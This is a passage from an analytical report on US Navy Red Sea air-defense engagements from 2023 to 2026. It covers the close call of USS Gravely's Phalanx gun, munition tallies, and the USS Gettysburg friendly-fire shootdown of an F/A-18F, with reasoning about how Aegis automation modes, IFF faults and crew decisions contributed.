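The crew may have tracked the missile properly but held their interceptors back. They may have wanted to conserve a limited supply, which Karako called a "capacity problem". If the missile at first seemed to be heading for empty water, the captain might have waited to see where it went. A friendly aircraft near the line of fire would have been another reason to wait.

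Saving money is the least convincing motive for waiting. Naval News argues that a captain puts the ship's survival first and leaves cost to planners, and that an interceptor costs far less than a billion-dollar destroyer. Van Tol told Navy Times that a kill by Phalanx was "obviously not an optimal situation", which is hard to reconcile with a deliberate plan to use it. The crew could still have waited for another reason and then run out of time.

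The evidence for this would be an order to hold fire, either on the ship's voice recordings or in a captain's written instructions, but no such order has appeared.

The most likely explanation for why the missile came so close is that the crew got a usable track late, or didn't recognize it as a missile until late. If earlier interceptors missed, the crew must have fired the first one late or had a run of bad luck. If the captain chose to wait, he accepted a great deal of risk for little gain. This judgment is based on timing and ordinary behavior, and it can't determine whether the radar failed to detect the missile or a person dismissed what the radar had detected.

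### Who authorized the burst

A Phalanx in stand-by can't fire, so somebody had enabled the gun, which rules out a repeat of what happened on Stark. Officials said Gravely "used" her gun, which could mean that it fired on an order or by itself.

The gun may already have been in automatic. Naval News writes that in high-threat areas Phalanx goes into an automatic anti-air mode, finding and destroying targets independently, and concludes that the intercept was less a choice by the captain than a necessity. The practice makes sense for a ship that expects missiles at night, but Naval News gives no source for it and doesn't claim to know how Gravely's crew had set the gun. The crew also had a reason to keep the gun in manual at times, because Gravely operated a helicopter, which had taken part in an attack on Houthi boats, and the carrier's jets were often in the air. Whether any friendly aircraft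 was near the ship at 11:30 that night is not public.

If the gun was in manual, an operator had to order the burst. The time available to do so depends on exactly how far away the missile broke up. The next table uses the earlier missile and bullet speeds and assumes a two-second burst whose last rounds destroyed the target. The last column starts at 3.6 km, where the gun opens fire in automatic, according to NavWeaps.

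| Missile destroyed at | Distance when the gun opened fire | Delay after the missile passed 3.6 km |
|---|---|---|
| One nautical mile (1,852 m) | 3.1 km | 1.7 seconds |
| One mile (1,609 m) | 2.8 km | 2.7 seconds |
| 1,000 m | 2.0 km | 5.4 seconds |
| 500 m | 1.3 km | 7.6 seconds |

If the gun destroyed the missile at almost exactly a mile, it opened fire within two or three seconds of the missile's reaching 3.6 km. That timing is consistent with a gun in automatic mode, or with an operator who had followed the missile in and was ready to fire. A delay of five seconds or more would look more like a person deciding whether to fire, but the gun could also have locked on late or missed with an earlier burst. Since the officials said only "within a mile", every row of the table is possible.

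The other possibility is that Aegis assigned the target. It may have sent its track to the gun, over the link that newer mounts have, to direct the gun's search. A watchstander in the CIC would still have had to order the shot, unless the crew had already set a rule letting the gun fire at targets like this one. Aegis could have assigned the target only if it had a track on the missile. If the ship's main radar never produced one, the gun must have found the missile with its own radar. A friendly label would also make an assignment unlikely, unless the rule ignored labels.

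The direction the missile came from would be another clue, if the Navy ever publishes it. Gravely's only Phalanx can't cover a sector ahead of the ship, so if the missile came from there, the ship must have turned before the gun could fire. If the crew turned it for that purpose, someone on board knew about the missile well before the burst. If the missile came from the side or behind, the gun could have fired without anyone doing anything.

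If the missile was only passing the ship, that would be slight evidence that a person ordered the shot. Naval News writes that in automatic mode the gun prioritizes targets heading for the ship and ignores those that have already passed. The limits for a missile crossing a mile away are not public, but it would presumably be less likely to trigger the gun than one flying straight in. An operator could still order a shot at it, perhaps to protect another ship.

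The evidence rules out a gun in stand-by but leaves all three possibilities open. Which one seems most plausible depends on what had gone wrong farther out. If interceptors had missed, the crew had known about the missile for some time, and an operator could have been waiting at the Phalanx console. If the crew had recognized the missile late or not at all, the simplest explanation is that the gun was already in automatic. Automatic fire is probably the best guess because late recognition seems the most likely cause, but that cause is also a guess.

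Even then, someone on Gravely had chosen that setting beforehand, perhaps hours earlier.

### Later accounts from the ship and the Navy

Cmdr. Brian Sánchez, who commanded Gravely, has since talked about the engagement on the Sea Control podcast, in the episode *Red Sea Combat with CDR Brian C. Sánchez*. The episode's published summary lists the gun engagement of 30 January alongside the fighting of 9 January, which it calls the "Battle of the BAM", after the Bab al-Mandab. The summary doesn't include the gun's setting or the reason the missile got so close. The interview is the obvious place to look for Sánchez's explanation, although he would have had to leave out anything classified.

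When the ship came home, he spoke much more generally, saying in Naval Surface Forces Atlantic's *USS Gravely Returns from Unprecedented Deployment* (2024) that his sailors had known "exactly what needed to be done when it mattered the most". The release covers nine months of air defense, escort work and strikes on Yemen but doesn't mention the Phalanx shot.

The crew's Combat Action Ribbon also adds little about what anyone did on a particular night. The Navy awarded it to the whole carrier strike group for "satisfactory performance under enemy fire" in the Red Sea area, according to Military Times' *Ike CSG crew receives Combat Action Ribbon for Red Sea fight* (2024). In April 2024 the Secretary of the Navy made sailors who had served in the region eligible for personal medals with devices for valor and combat. A citation for Gravely's TAO or Phalanx operator could describe that person's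 part in the shot, but no such citation for 30 January appears to be public.

The War Zone expected CENTCOM to examine how and why Gravely needed the gun. If CENTCOM did, it appears not to have released the findings by October 2026.

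## Other close approaches and gun engagements, 2023 to 2025

According to the officials who spoke to CNN, the missile near Gravely was the closest a Houthi attack had come to a US warship as of the end of January 2024. The only closer approach reported since then was on 15 June 2025, when a drone came within a few hundred feet of the destroyer USS Thomas Hudner off Israel before the ship's five-inch gun destroyed it. For most of the other attacks, public accounts don't give a distance.

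### Two drones off Israel

The details come from Naval News' *Suicide Drones Closed Within a Mile of U.S. Destroyer Defending Israel*, which relies on one anonymous Navy official. Thomas Hudner was on its way home to Florida when the Secretary of Defense sent it to help defend Israel against Iranian ballistic missiles. On the ship's first night of fighting, several unidentified drones circled it at 7,500 feet (2.3 km). Most kept their distance, but one then dropped several thousand feet and accelerated toward the ship.

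The crew made a series of evasive maneuvers to find out whether the drone was hostile, and judged that it was. An Evolved Sea Sparrow missile hit it less than a mile from the ship. The crew only then noticed a second drone close behind the first. It was already too near for the ship's missiles, and the five-inch gun hit it with the third shot.

If the official's account is right, the ship narrowly escaped being hit. The gun fires 16 to 20 rounds a minute, so the third shot left the barrel six to 7.5 seconds after the first. A drone flying at 70 m/s, the speed of a Samad, covers 420 to 525 m in that time. If the last shell hit the drone 100 m from the ship, the drone was about 520 to 625 m away when the gun opened fire. The gun could not have fired a fourth shot in time, because it takes at least three seconds to fire again and the drone would have covered the last 100 m in less than two.

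Naval News doesn't mention Phalanx. The second drone may have been outside the gun's arc, or too slow to meet the gun's criteria for a threat. The crew may also have had Phalanx in manual or stand-by mode.

The article is unclear about who fired the gun. According to the article, the crew maneuvered the ship, but the ship's "combat management system decided" to use the five-inch gun. Taken literally, that would mean Aegis chose the weapon and perhaps fired it without an order. The phrase may equally be a reporter's shorthand for the people and computers in the CIC. If the second drone was 1.5 km away when the crew noticed it, they had about 13 seconds before the gun opened fire, enough time for a person to give the order.

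| Case | What came close | Reported distance | Time to impact from there | Weapon used | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravely, 30 January 2024 | Cruise missile | Within a mile | About 5 seconds or less | Phalanx | High; several officials agree |
| Thomas Hudner, 15 June 2025 | First drone | Less than a mile | About 23 seconds or less | Evolved Sea Sparrow | Moderate; one anonymous official |
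| Thomas Hudner, 15 June 2025 | Second drone | A few hundred feet | 1 to 2 seconds | Five-inch gun | Moderate; the same official |

The times assume that the missile flew at 306 m/s, the drones flew at 70 m/s, and all of them flew straight at the ship. A drone a mile away leaves the crew as much time as a cruise missile 7 km away, so the first drone was much less urgent than Gravely's missile.

The Navy has confirmed that Thomas Hudner was one of five destroyers that helped defend Israel that month, according to Military Times' *Navy destroyers intercepted Iranian missiles, service confirms*. The ship also came home with markings for four drone kills. These are consistent with the account but don't prove it, because her crew had already shot down Houthi drones in November 2023 and some of the markings may be for those.

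The case is also relevant to Gravely because it shows that a crew can end up in a close engagement by choosing to wait. Thomas Hudner's crew had detected a possible attacker but let it get within a mile because they wanted to identify it. However, the drones had been circling in view for some time, and the crew could watch how one reacted when the ship turned, a test that would not be possible with a sea-skimming missile.

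### Attacks with no published distance

The other well-known attacks can't go in the table, because the accounts give the number of weapons without the distance at which the ships stopped them. That removes six:

- USS Carney, 19 October 2023, the ten-hour fight.
- USS Laboon and other ships, 9 January 2024, the attack with 21 drones and missiles.
- Carney again, 26 January 2024. The crew shot down a ballistic missile over the Gulf of Aden. An official called it the first direct Houthi attack on a US warship in the campaign, Gambrell and Copp (2024), in *Houthis attack U.S. warship, escalating Middle East crisis*, report.
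- Carney, 5 March 2024. US forces shot down a ballistic missile and three drones launched toward the ship, according to U.S. Central Command.
- Laboon, March 2024. The Houthis fired a "close-range ballistic missile" toward the ship and missed, in a CENTCOM statement quoted by Crisis Group.
- USS Stockdale and USS Spruance, November 2024. At least eight drones, five anti-ship ballistic missiles and three anti-ship cruise missiles attacked the two destroyers near the Bab al-Mandab, the Pentagon's press secretary said in Morris, in *US warships destroy attacking Houthi drone swarm missile salvo*.

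In the Laboon statement, "close-range" refers to how far that type of missile can fly, not how near this one came to the ship.

In November 2023, CENTCOM said that two ballistic missiles had landed about ten nautical miles (19 km) from USS Mason.

The officials who spoke to CNN said that intercepts before Gravely's took place eight miles or more away, which partly fills the gap for the early attacks. If they are right, that figure covers the missiles in the first three attacks on the list, but not the drones, which a crew might let come nearer while identifying them. No official has made a similar public statement about the year that followed, when Stockdale and Spruance faced 16 weapons in one attack.

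The Navy almost certainly has the missing distances. Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, the head of the Navy's surface forces, said ships send terabytes of data ashore after an engagement so that specialists can reconstruct it. The first reconstruction took about 40 days, but by January 2025 the process took about 48 hours, according to *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired* (Ziezulewicz, 2025).

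Houthi claims cannot reliably fill gaps in the US record. USNI News' *Timeline Conflict in the Red Sea* (2024) reports that the Houthi spokesman claimed an attack on the carrier Harry S. Truman and her escorts on 6 January 2025, with "two winged missiles and four drones", and that CENTCOM did not acknowledge it. That March he claimed another attack on the same group, with 18 missiles and one drone. A US official told Task & Purpose that the Houthis had fired 11 drones and one ballistic missile, which fell into the sea and posed no threat to the ships.

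By January 2025, US ships, aircraft and submarines had engaged more than 400 Houthi drones and missiles, Ziezulewicz writes. Only one, the missile that approached Gravely, is publicly known to have come within a mile of a US warship, which is about a quarter of one percent of the total. The true share could be higher, since that close call became public only because officials talked to reporters anonymously. The rate for cruise missiles alone must also be higher, because many of the 400 were drones, but nobody has published separate counts.

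### When ships used their guns

A kill with the five-inch gun does not always mean that the target came close. *How prolonged engagements at sea put the Navy in an unexpected position* (Clark, 2025) gives two reasons for using the gun: some targets were slow, and others were too close for missiles. The second drone that Thomas Hudner engaged was too close. Stockdale's crew also shot down a drone with the five-inch gun during the ship's deployment in late 2024, but without a distance it is unclear which reason applied.

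Carney used its five-inch gun from the start. Justin Parker, the ship's radar technician, heard it firing along with the missiles on 19 October 2023, according to *USS Carney* (Rooney, 2024). The Maritime Executive calls Gravely's engagement only the second time a Houthi weapon had got close enough for a coalition warship to use guns, which is an undercount unless its count excludes five-inch guns.

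The first case on its count was HMS Diamond, a British destroyer. On 9 January 2024, during the same large attack that Laboon helped to defeat, Diamond shot down seven drones, one of them with a 30 mm gun. The Maritime Executive describes this as the Royal Navy's first confirmed kill of an aircraft with antiaircraft guns since the Korean War. A 30 mm gun has a much shorter range than a five-inch gun, so the drone was probably fairly near, but the report doesn't include the distance. Even if the drone got as close as the missile did to Gravely, Diamond's crew would have had four times as long to respond as Gravely's crew had.

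The Danish frigate Iver Huitfeldt shot down four drones in March 2024 despite faults in her radar, missiles and ammunition. According to Danish press reports, her crew couldn't launch missiles for about half an hour, and some of her gun's shells burst soon after leaving the barrel.

Bath's formula can show how much such faults matter, using invented percentages that are not estimates for the frigate. If three layers each stop 70% of incoming missiles, 2.7% get through. If the missile layer is lost and the gun's chance is halved to 35%, 19.5% get through, about seven times as many. The frigate's faults affected two layers on the same day, and a crew counting on one layer to cover for the other would have been poorly protected against something faster than a drone. The Danish ship uses a different combat system from a US destroyer, so her faults are not evidence that Gravely had any.

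### Which layers did the work

In January 2025 McLane disclosed how many munitions the Navy's surface ships had fired over the previous 15 months. Ziezulewicz has the breakdown:

| Munition | Number fired | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| SM-2 | 120 | 32% |
| SM-6 | 80 | 21% |
| Evolved Sea Sparrow and SM-3 combined | 20 | 5% |
| Five-inch shells | 160 | 42% |
| Total | 380 | 100% |

This is the source of the often-quoted "almost 400". Clark describes the five-inch shells as extra, which would bring the total to roughly 550, but the breakdown adds up to 380 only if the shells are included.

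*Navy's Fight in Red Sea Used 220 Missiles* (2025), a Military.com report, states that the ships fired 220 missiles and 160 shells in 380 engagements. Since 220 and 160 add up to 380, each engagement would have involved exactly one missile or one shell. That can't be right if crews ever fired twice at the same target, so 380 is probably the number of munitions fired rather than the number of engagements.

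The long-range SM-2s and SM-6s made up 200 of the 220 missiles, or 91%. The SM-3s, which intercept ballistic missiles in space, were probably used to defend Israel from Iranian attacks. US forces used about a dozen on 1 October 2024 alone, according to a CSIS analyst quoted by Janes. If McLane's total includes those, at most about eight of the remaining 20 missiles were Evolved Sea Sparrows.

The count shows which weapons the crews chose, but it doesn't show whether the outer layer stopped nearly everything far away, because a crew can also fire an SM-2 at a missile 10 km from the ship. Still, if many missiles had got past the outer layer, crews would probably have fired more than a handful of Evolved Sea Sparrows, at least on ships that carried them.

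The Navy also began firing Standard Missiles more slowly. It took four months to fire the first hundred or so, by February 2024, and about 11 months to fire most of the second hundred. McLane said ships were dealing with "more modest threats", such as drones, by using the five-inch gun and jamming, with help from aircraft. Fewer attacks, or ships spending less time near Yemen, would also have slowed the pace.

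McLane's count leaves out Phalanx rounds. A two-second burst uses 150 rounds, so including Gravely's burst would have added almost as many rounds as the five-inch guns fired in 15 months. The count also leaves out decoys, jamming, and weapons fired by aircraft, so a count like this can miss an entire attack. In the March 2025 attack on the Truman's group, which came after the count, Air Force jets shot down all 11 drones over about 12 hours.

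### Why 380 shots are not 380 kills

McLane said the ships were using "about two rounds per incoming missile". If he meant only missiles, the 220 missiles would have been fired at about 110 targets. If he was also counting shells, the 380 munitions would have been fired at about 190. In either case, some of those targets may have survived the first shots or escaped.

Nor does the average of two reveal how often an interceptor hits. Suppose a crew always fires two at once and each has a 70% chance of hitting. The pair stops the missile 91% of the time, and the average is two shots per target by definition. Now suppose that the crew fires one at a time and keeps going until the target is destroyed. If each shot has a chance $p$ of hitting, the average number needed is

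$$\frac{1}{p}$$

which is two when $p$ is 50%. The same public figure therefore fits a rather good interceptor fired in pairs and a mediocre one fired singly.

Naval News reports that during the defense of Israel, the crew of Thomas Hudner fired at least 23 Standard Missiles and had at least nine confirmed kills, or about 2.6 missiles for each confirmed kill. Some of the other missiles may have missed, some may have been second shots at an incoming missile that the first had already destroyed, and some may have made hits that nobody could confirm.

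Estimating kills from the number of rounds fired is even harder for the gun. 160 shells would account for 53 drones at three shells per drone, as with Thomas Hudner, but only eight at 20 shells per drone. A crew can also fire several shells without a kill. In 2026 a US ship's five-inch gun missed an Iranian vessel several times after the vessel came too close to the carrier Abraham Lincoln, according to CBS News' *U.S. fired at Iranian vessel that approached aircraft carrier, officials say*. A boat is larger and slower than a missile, although shooting at one is a different task.

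If ships fired at 110 to 190 targets, aircraft and other means must have dealt with more than half of the 400-odd weapons the Navy engaged. This inference is rough, since "engaged" may mean different things in the two figures. But it suggests that jets, whose pilots decided when to fire, often dealt with more targets than any weapon on the destroyers did.

Carney's record is also ambiguous. Rooney writes that the ship finished her time in the Red Sea with 51 "combat engagements", but he doesn't explain whether the 19 drones and missiles she shot down in about ten hours on 19 October count as one engagement or 19.

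### Phalanx since January 2024

The gun had been fired in combat before Gravely used it. USS Jarrett fired a burst in the Gulf War, and Lendon, citing the manufacturer, notes that land-based versions had also been used in combat by then.

No official has publicly confirmed that a US ship has fired its Phalanx again since then, in the Red Sea or elsewhere. The most likely place for another firing is the Strait of Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, where Iranian forces repeatedly attacked US destroyers in 2026. Two destroyers entered the Gulf through an Iranian barrage in early May, defense officials said in CBS News' *2 U.S. Navy destroyers transit Strait of Hormuz after dodging Iranian onslaught*. On 7 May Iran launched missiles, drones and small boats at USS Truxtun, USS Rafael Peralta and USS Mason as they left the Gulf. None of the three was hit, according to U.S. Central Command's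 *CENTCOM Protects U.S. Warships Transiting Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

One report, Pulse Nigeria's *US Navy destroys Iranian missile facilities following attack on ships*, lists "Phalanx Gatling guns" among the weapons that stopped the attack, but gives no source. The Greek outlet enikos.gr's *Ιράν* notes that CENTCOM hadn't specified the weapons, and lists Phalanx as something the ships carry. A writer could easily misreport a weapon the ships carry as one they used.

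The claim may still be true. Wills (2026), in *Damn the Cruise Missiles and Full Speed Ahead in Hormuz*, cites initial reports that Iranian attacks nearly hit or damaged US warships several times. He gives no distances or weapons, but a crew would want Phalanx in automatic during attacks that close. CENTCOM's silence is only weak evidence against the claim, because its announcement about Gravely didn't mention Phalanx either.

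Other cases from 2026 are equally unclear. *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (Bahtic, 2026) reports that Spruance shot down 12 drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles during a deployment that included fighting between February and August. The tally doesn't show which weapon made each kill, so any of the four cruise missiles could have reached Phalanx's range.

In September, Iran twice fired ballistic missiles at a US warship within two days. The ship "successfully evaded" them, according to U.S. Central Command's *U.S. Destroys 5 IRGC Tankers After Iran Targets Another American Warship* (2026). Ynet's *US destroys 5 Iranian tankers after attacks on warship* reports that a carrier and a destroyer had also escaped ballistic missiles a few days earlier. "Evaded" could mean that the ships maneuvered, used decoys or were lucky. Phalanx is an unlikely explanation,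 since a missile diving at Mach 3 would cross the last 3.6 km in about three and a half seconds.

Gravely's engagement is therefore the only confirmed combat use of Phalanx by a US ship between October 2023 and late 2026, though there may have been others.

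## USS Gettysburg, 22 December 2024: friendly jets taken for cruise missiles

The Navy hasn't explained what happened aboard Gravely, but it has released a 152-page investigation of a mistake by another crew in the Red Sea. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles at US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The crew took the jets for Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles. The first SM-2 destroyed one jet, whose two aviators ejected and survived, and the second narrowly missed another.

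Gettysburg is larger than a destroyer, but she runs the same Aegis combat system, fires the same Standard Missiles and faced the same Houthi weapons. A major upgrade had made her Aegis system one of the most modern in service, according to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*. Her crew also directed air defense for the whole carrier strike group, so they had more to keep track of than the crew of a destroyer sailing alone.

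The Navy released the report on 4 December 2025, with three others about the same deployment. It blacked out more of this one than of the other three, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025).

### The time of the shots

Published accounts disagree about the hour and date, mostly because of time zones. Air Force Times, which has the fullest account of the report, puts the launches at 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. Zulu time (the military's name for Coordinated Universal Time) on 21 December. Yemen is three hours ahead, so the local time was about 2:25 a.m. on 22 December. That fits US Central Command's first statement, which placed the shootdown in the "early morning hours of 22 December", as Fabey reported in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

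The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* dates the incident to 21 December, which is right in Zulu time. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the time as "shortly before 2 a.m. local time", perhaps based on a clock set two hours ahead of Zulu instead of three. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes "around 0300", which is probably a round number.

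The times below are local, three hours later than those in Air Force Times. The newspaper labels only some of its times as Zulu, so the conversion assumes the rest are too.

### The evening before

Truman had been in the Red Sea for about a week and Gettysburg for three days. At about 8 p.m. on 21 December, the carrier's jets took off for the group's first strike on Houthi positions in Yemen. Gettysburg's crew had not helped plan the strike. Several members of the CIC watch didn't understand when the jets would leave and return or how the Houthis might respond, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The carrier's air wing had prepared an air defense briefing, but not every unit involved had received it.

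Link 16, the data link the ships and jets use to share their tracks, failed at about 9 p.m. and stayed down until just after midnight. It was back more than two hours before the shots, but investigators found that it had been working noticeably worse than usual in the preceding weeks and hours.

The Houthis then attacked sooner than Gettysburg's crew had expected. Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment* cites the report as saying that the strike group spent several hours defending itself. A US official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* said two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones were shot down, with reports of more drones in the air. That is a small attack by Red Sea standards, so the number of targets alone can hardly have overwhelmed the crew.

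In response, commanders switched some of the strike jets to defending the ships. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded Gettysburg, told investigators that the change surprised him, and he called his superiors to raise his concern. It presumably meant that jets would return at times his watch team didn't expect.

### From friendly to unknown to cruise missile

The defending jets eventually got orders to return to the carrier. The Aviationist lists four things that happened at around the same time:

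- The CIC watch changed over.
- Gettysburg's helicopter came in to land. The crew had to reduce the coverage of the ship's main radar while it did so, and restored it only shortly before the shots.
- The ship's IFF equipment malfunctioned.
- The radar on the E-2D Hawkeye overhead also malfunctioned.

Some radio calls from the returning aircraft went unanswered, and observers on Gettysburg believed that all the friendly jets had landed. The ship's displays showed the two Super Hornets as "unknown" instead of "friendly". The team in the combat information center then mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

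Eyer writes that at least one operator on Gettysburg received a friendly IFF reply from the first jet. In his account, the crew then reduced the radar coverage for the helicopter and lost the jet. When they detected it again, an operator labeled it a "Vampire", the Navy's word for an incoming anti-ship missile. Eyer published this before the report came out and relied on unnamed sources. The report supports what he says about the helicopter and the IFF trouble, but press coverage of the report doesn't mention the early friendly reply.

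If he is right, the timing was unlucky. A radar that loses a jet and finds it again may start a new track without the old label. A watchstander who remembered the jet could have put the label back, but the watch was changing over.

### Two launches in less than two minutes

Press accounts of the report are clear that Hodges made the decision to engage. Someone may have recommended the shot to him, but the accounts don't identify anyone who did.

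The first jet had been refueling other aircraft. Its crew saw an SM-2 rise from Gettysburg and assumed it was chasing a drone they had been looking for. The missile climbed to the top of its arc, then turned toward them. "Are you seeing this?" the pilot asked the weapon systems officer, who answered that he was watching it. They ejected just before the missile struck.

A second Super Hornet was about a minute behind and had recently refueled from the first. Its crew saw the explosion, then saw Gettysburg fire again. They made several mayday calls, according to a Business Insider article that Ubiratã Online reposted, and the pilot lit the afterburners to outrun the missile. He had his hand on the ejection handle but asked for "one more second". The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths (roughly 18 to 37 m) behind them. The Aviationist reports 100 feet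 (30 m). The aviators felt the jet shake as the missile went by and saw it explode in the water. Their account doesn't support the idea that somebody stopped the missile, which The Washington Times (2025) might suggest by writing that it "deactivated before impact".

Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times and Business Insider. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* says only that the ship "tracked" this jet, which would be routine, since Aegis tracks everything it can. None of the three explains why the crew held fire.

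People elsewhere in the strike group began to realize the mistake. At 2:25 a.m. the group's legal officer noticed blue tracks, which mark friendly forces, where a supposed cruise missile had been. Then someone said over a radio circuit, "Stop shooting at us."

The battle watch captain, who runs the watch for the strike group's admiral, could have halted the shooting with an order to hold or cease fire, but gave none for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement at 2:25. Both missiles had left the ship by the end of 2:26, so only an order within the first minute or two could have prevented the second launch. Investigators found that the admiral should have stopped that shot. According to TWZ, the crew ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire, which must have come from someone other than the battle watch captain.

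### What the missing IFF reply was worth

Gettysburg's IFF had been failing intermittently in several ways. Sometimes the displays showed old replies, and sometimes they failed to show replies in Mode 5, the encrypted form of IFF that US military aircraft use. The watchstanders on duty that night did not know about the fault. (The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown, but the same article lists the IFF malfunction among the causes.)

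The crew's ignorance of the fault mattered because it changed what a missing reply meant. Let $M$ mean that a track is a missile, $J$ that it is a friendly jet, and $S$ that the display shows no friendly reply. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the track is a missile:

$$\frac{P(M\mid S)}{P(J\mid S)}=\frac{P(M)}{P(J)}\times\frac{P(S\mid M)}{P(S\mid J)}$$

A missile never sends a friendly reply, so $P(S\mid M)$ is 1. A missing reply multiplies the odds of a missile by 100 if a healthy IFF misses one jet in a hundred, but only by 2 if a faulty one misses half of them. The odds also depend on how many jets the crew thinks are still out. In the table below, the first row assumes ten jets in the air for every missile, and the second assumes ten missiles for every jet, because the crew thinks the jets have landed. All these numbers are invented.

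| What the crew believes about the jets | Chance of a missile if IFF is healthy | Chance of a missile if IFF misses half the jets |
|---|---|---|
| Many are still out | 91% | 17% |
| Nearly all have landed | 99.9% | 95% |

The crew thought their IFF worked and the jets were back. If both had been true, the track would almost certainly have been a missile. But the IFF was faulty and jets were still out, so on these numbers the track was probably a jet. If the crew had corrected only one of the two beliefs, a missile would still have seemed more than 90% likely.

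But IFF should not have been the only evidence. A jet on Link 16 regularly broadcasts its position and identity in PPLI messages. Another network, the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), combines radar data from several ships and aircraft. Eyer writes that CEC was down that night and that Gettysburg had failed to report it.

He also blames the Aegis program that processes identification information. He says it had faults that nobody had disclosed to the ship, and that three kinds of message could get stuck in it: IFF replies, PPLI messages and reports from the operators who recognize aircraft by their radar signals. Investigators confirmed problems with IFF and PPLI on Gettysburg, and a Navy official told reporters that the IFF fault involved software on other ships too. His claim about the operators' reports has no such public support.

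A shared program would make the protection much weaker. Three independent sources that each fail one time in ten all fail together one time in a thousand. If all three depend on a program that fails one time in ten, the crew can lose all three one time in ten.

### A crew that hardly knew the strike group

The cruiser and the carrier spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart. Gettysburg operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. The Navy had planned a 10-day group exercise before the deployment but cut it to two days because the East Coast was short of refueling ships. One strike group official told investigators that the group never got the chance to find out what didn't work and try something else.

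Watchstanders who have practiced with an air wing know roughly how its jets return to the carrier, so they may notice when an apparent missile is flying where and when they would expect a jet. Gettysburg's watch team had little of that experience. Eyer also writes that the ship performed poorly in training before the deployment and that the Navy certified her anyway because it had too few cruisers, but he doesn't say how he knows this. Investigators did find that watchstander proficiency was "deficient" on the ship and across the force.

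They also found a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when someone is about to make a mistake. They concluded that watchstanders across the group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". Eyer describes two people who might have prevented it. One, on the carrier, said over the air defense radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but not persistently or forcefully enough for anyone to act. The other, on Gettysburg, recognized the jet from its radar signals and apparently reported it by pressing a button instead of telling the captain aloud.

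A junior watchstander might stay quiet for several plausible reasons. The group had just been under attack, the watch had just changed, and fatigue may have dulled judgment. A sailor who is 70% sure that a track is friendly also has to consider what happens if the ship holds fire and the track turns out to be hostile.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) gives three causes in its official summary: too little integrated training, too little forceful backup on the cruiser and too little cohesion across the group. The summary does not list equipment as a cause, although the report itself discusses it at some length. A reader who saw only the summary would think the crew had misread accurate displays.

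### The captain's decision

Investigators put most of the blame on Hodges. They found that he had "low situational awareness" and that his CIC team "was unable to help him regain it". They concluded that his decision to engage was "neither reasonable nor prudent". (TWZ prints "neither responsible nor prudent", but five other outlets have "reasonable".) The investigators judged the decision against all the information available to him, which is a severe test because much of it was on other people's screens when he had to decide. But they also held that he could have understood and reduced the problems with equipment and crew proficiency beforehand.

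The captain left the ship in January 2025. According to several accounts, the Navy "relieved" him, a word it uses both for firing a captain and for an ordinary handover. The Washington Times reports that he had completed a standard two-year tour, and Eyer writes that he was not fired. The Navy has refused to publish any punishments.

Officers above him also drew criticism. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, then the commander of US naval forces in the Middle East, wrote in his endorsement that he himself had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" from the group's equipment problems and inexperience.

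### The corrections to Aegis

By December 2025, the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the shootdown, a senior officer told reporters. The lost jet cost roughly $60 million, according to Business Insider. The Navy's spending went toward several software problems it had identified during the fighting, which involved more than 30 of its ships, so the total covers more than repairs to Gettysburg.

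One of those problems was the way Aegis handled IFF. The Navy official said it "was not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board". He said the Navy had worked to get the software fixed, but that the wider effort was still under way. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives.

Other Aegis crews had therefore probably been fighting with the same fault. The fault does little to explain the missile near Gravely, because a missing IFF reply makes a friend look unknown but doesn't change how a missile looks. A stale reply on the display could conceivably make a missile look friendly, but nobody has reported this happening.

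### Which Aegis setting the ship was using

Press accounts of the report don't include the Aegis setting or whether the system recommended engaging the jets. If the report covers either, that information may be in the parts the Navy blacked out.

The public evidence points strongly to a person ordering or approving each shot. Investigators examined the captain's "decision to shoot" against what he could have known at that moment, which would be an odd way to describe a rule he had activated hours earlier. Bradley Martin, the retired officer quoted earlier, referred to "the order to fire" when he discussed the investigation with Task & Purpose. The third jet is also evidence, because in Auto-Special a rule that matched the first two jets would quite likely have matched the third, and Aegis would have fired unless somebody intervened.

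This makes Auto-Special unlikely, but the ship could have been in manual, in semi-auto or in auto with a person approving the launch. In manual, the crew themselves would have had to pick out the jets as targets. In semi-auto, Aegis may have suggested the engagement, and a captain who had lost track of the situation may have accepted it. Breaking Defense reports that the crew relied too much on the accuracy of information from the ship's technology. That could mean the captain accepted a bad suggestion, but it could equally mean the crew believed the word "unknown" on a display.

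Eyer adds that Aegis automatically sends an IFF challenge before every missile launch and won't fire at a target that gives a valid Mode 5 reply. If so, Gettysburg had an automatic safeguard even though a person was in charge of firing. But the safeguard works only if the system receives the reply, and on a ship whose IFF replies could get stuck, a friendly jet could look the same as a missile.

### Would anything else have prevented the shots?

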